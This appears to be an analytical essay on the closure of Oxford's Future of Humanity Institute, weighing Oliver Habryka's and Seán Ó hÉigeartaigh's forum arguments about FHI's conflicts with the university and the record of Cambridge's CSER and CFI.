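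Every former staff member the journalist Tom Ough spoke to for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* thought measures such as the freeze were meant to stifle FHI's work. By their count, it had once taken 308 emails to get a single small grant paid into FHI's account. The university complained that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. FHI had also outgrown the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty's chair declined to comment and Oxford gave Ough only a vague statement, so most public information about the university's reasons comes from FHI's side.

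### Habryka's case against the Cambridge centres

Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, thought Bostrom had been right to resist. In his view, universities press unusual research centres to become conventional, and most give in, becoming respectable but producing little of interest. Bostrom accepted years of conflict instead, and FHI went on producing important ideas. Habryka could not think of another institution in a similar position that had kept its independence for as long.

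He thought FHI should have fought harder, for example by threatening to leave Oxford. Even if that had closed FHI sooner, he thought it would have been better than a slow loss of coherence. Bostrom came to a similar view, telling Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

Habryka cited CSER and CFI as examples of what happens to centres that take the other path. He wrote that they had "overall caused more harm than good" and that he wished they did not exist. He gave almost no reasons in the discussion, but he had set some out five years earlier.

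In 2019 Habryka helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. One grant, of $75,080, was for Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at CFI, to study how short-term and long-term AI policy are connected. Because CFI would receive the money, Habryka also assessed CFI and CSER. His assessment, which the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published alongside its grants, concentrates on one article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the executive directors of CFI and CSER.

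Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the split between people worried about AI's present effects and people worried about its distant ones was a mistake. They thought design choices, regulations and institutions established now could shape what happens much later. Habryka had several objections:

- They counted widespread job losses as a long-term concern, alongside AI that escapes human control. Habryka thought the second was so much worse that the two did not belong in one category. He also complained that all their concrete examples came from the first.
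- They suggested that rules requiring AI systems to be explainable would direct money towards more transparent systems. Habryka replied that nobody knew how to define explainability for modern systems, so such a rule would be either meaningless or harmful.
- They suggested that a rule reserving decisions to kill for humans could influence how AI develops. Habryka cited Bostrom's doubt that much would be gained if a 19-year-old simply pressed a button whenever a screen told him to fire.
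- They tied long-term risks to subjects on which people had already taken sides, such as unemployment. Habryka feared this would make it harder for people to cooperate on the long-term risks.

He read the article as "a statement of diplomacy" that hid real differences in how the two camps think. He compared the camps to physics and architecture, which deal with many of the same objects but need different kinds of reasoning.

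These are serious criticisms of the article, and the one about explainability is the strongest, because a regulator cannot enforce a requirement that nobody can define. But criticisms of one article are weak evidence about two research centres. Habryka said the article's problems were mostly typical of CSER's and CFI's work, but admitted he had not written enough to justify that claim. The 2020 papers on AI safety problems and on warning signs of a breakthrough are some evidence against it, because neither subject is a short-term worry presented as a long-term one.

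Habryka's 2019 assessment also gives little support to his later argument about universities. He attributed the article's faults to the difficulty of gaining influence over AI policy, not to Cambridge, and praised the centres for letting researchers, including Whittlestone and Shahar Avin of CSER, work there with "relatively little institutional oversight". By 2024 he thought the centres had done net harm, but in 2019 he worried only that their efforts to shape the debate "may have net-negative consequences".

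In her reply to the Long-Term Future Fund, Whittlestone said some of the disagreement was probably fundamental, but much of it might come from poor communication. She thought both centres could do more to explain their priorities to effective altruists. In 2024 Habryka said he had changed his mind about parts of the assessment, without saying which, but still considered it a decent place to start.

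### Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply

Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI for four years from 2011, and his job included dealing with the faculty. He thought Bostrom's handling of that relationship was probably the biggest single cause of FHI's closure. He called it "garden variety incompetence", repeating a phrase from an earlier comment, and later said he would have worded this differently in another context.

He argued that Habryka was conflating three things: having an independent intellectual vision, following the university's procedures, and staying on good terms with its administrators. He thought a centre that wants to pursue strange ideas should try to be easy to work with in other ways. FHI had instead fought over matters as small as fonts and expensive cups, he said, and used up goodwill it needed for more important disputes.

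Ó hÉigeartaigh's best example was the faculty's head of administration. FHI's staff regarded the man as a petty tyrant when Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly everything FHI wanted was possible, though it sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone in advance. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife stuck at an airport.

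Other insiders support parts of this account. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, which he showed Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, conceded in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI had not invested enough in university politics. Another former staff member, who had also dealt with the faculty, praised Ó hÉigeartaigh's work but divided the blame differently, comparing the job to being caught between two belt grinders.

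Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Oxford had behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect of a huge and very old institution. He added that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from its reputation. He also said Bostrom had made some correct decisions that he, Ó hÉigeartaigh, would not have had the courage to stick to.

He said less about Cambridge. He disagreed that CSER and CFI had been bad for the world, but said they were "quite different" from what he would have built, probably better in some ways and perhaps worse in others. He did not give examples.

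### The argument about evidence

Several forum users objected to how Habryka had made his case. One said that such hostile claims needed proportionate evidence, especially when they reflected on a particular person's integrity. Another, who had once donated to CSER, asked which of its actions had been harmful. Habryka said the discussion was a poor place to answer and offered to explain in a call.

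Habryka also argued that people praise organisations all the time without proof, so demanding proof only from critics makes the public picture too favourable. One reader answered that people already allow for this by discounting praise and taking criticism more seriously, so unsupported criticism can do more damage than unsupported praise does good. Habryka agreed that this happens.

Habryka's principle is a fair defence of his right to state an opinion, but it gives nobody else a reason to share it. Readers who want to know whether CSER did harm still have only the 2019 assessment to rely on. Ó hÉigeartaigh had some sympathy with Habryka here and doubted that a book-length critique and an equally long reply would be worth everyone's time.

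Habryka partly changed his mind about FHI after reading Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer reply and talking privately to others who had worked there. He became more sympathetic to the view that people were rewriting history to make the university the villain. He accepted that FHI's lack of "empathy and practicality" had hurt both sides, though he still thought the university had done some unreasonable things. He did not withdraw his criticism of CSER and CFI.

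### Does cooperation cost independence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction fits many of FHI's quarrels with Oxford. Using Outlook or filling in a risk assessment would not have changed what anyone thought about AI. His story about the administrator shows that cooperation could get results, at least in the early 2010s. He suspected that relations later became too bad for cooperation to work.

University rules on hiring and funding can prevent research even if no one objects to the research itself. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's FHI, led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. According to Ough, a donor offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money was for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened.

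Academic expectations can also affect the research itself. Sandberg recalled that FHI's early staff felt "strongly constrained" to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Some new researchers had to satisfy faculty from outside FHI who sat on appointment panels. But much of this pressure came from a shortage of unrestricted money, and FHI still did important work, publishing 40 journal papers in under two years, some of which became widely cited.

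There is much less evidence for Cambridge. Nobody in the forum discussion named a project that the university had blocked or a conclusion that it had softened. The clearest drawback of fitting in at CSER is probably that researchers have less time for research, not that their conclusions are restricted. CSER's new assistant professors must run a degree as well as do research, whereas FHI did not require its researchers to teach.

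The institute might reduce the kind of friction FHI faced. Bostrom complained that his hosts were used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another, while FHI needed to change subjects quickly. The institute should understand such needs better than a philosophy faculty would, though the School above it could still impose a freeze.

### Survival or ideas

Habryka judged FHI by its ideas, and by that measure it has a strong record. Its researchers helped to establish existential risk as a field of study, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. Ough credits Jan Leike, who once worked at FHI, with helping to create the method of training AI on human feedback that is now used for major language models. FHI's work has continued in other organisations since its closure.

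Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he was right, FHI could meet its own standard and still fall short of the faculty's. CSER faces a similar problem because its case for a permanent director rests on teaching rather than ideas.

However, a centre's survival is hard to separate from its ideas. For more than three years before it closed, FHI could not hire anyone, and it lost the chance to expand Kulveit's forecasts. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cared about FHI's ideas, and complained partly that avoidable quarrels had cut them short. CSER has survived and now has an endowed chair, but that does not show that its research is at least as good as FHI's.

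A fair comparison would also account for the centres' ages and staff. FHI opened seven years before CSER's founders announced their plans, when hardly anyone else was studying these questions, and Bostrom led it. Those advantages may explain its greater influence better than its quarrels with Oxford do.

### Who sets a centre's direction

Ó hÉigeartaigh had much less control over CSER and CFI than Bostrom had over FHI, though Habryka treated the two centres' record as a test of Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement. Ó hÉigeartaigh took the CSER job somewhat reluctantly, at Bostrom's encouragement. He was far from being a professor, and CSER already had a board of senior professors, most of whom did not work on existential risk and held quite different views from his. The founder who agreed with him most chose not to be involved in running the centre.

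In 2015 he talked to Bostrom about resigning because he saw how much the arrangement might limit his influence. Bostrom persuaded him to stay. He described his work at CSER as carrying out a shared vision, in which his influence was "one of many". At CFI he ran one of several programmes. Looking back, he thought someone who wanted to realise their own vision should have become a professor first and then started something smaller.

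This is one man's account of his own career, and no board member gave another version in the discussion. He also co-wrote the article that Habryka criticised, so he shares responsibility for it. But if he is right, the professors on CSER's board largely set its direction. Habryka describes a centre giving way to its university, which overlooks the possibility that the academics who founded and oversaw CSER wanted something different from FHI.

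The institute has added another set of senior people above the centres, including Cave, who co-wrote the article. CSER's endowed chair may matter more to its independence than the institute does, because the holder should have the seniority that Ó hÉigeartaigh lacked.
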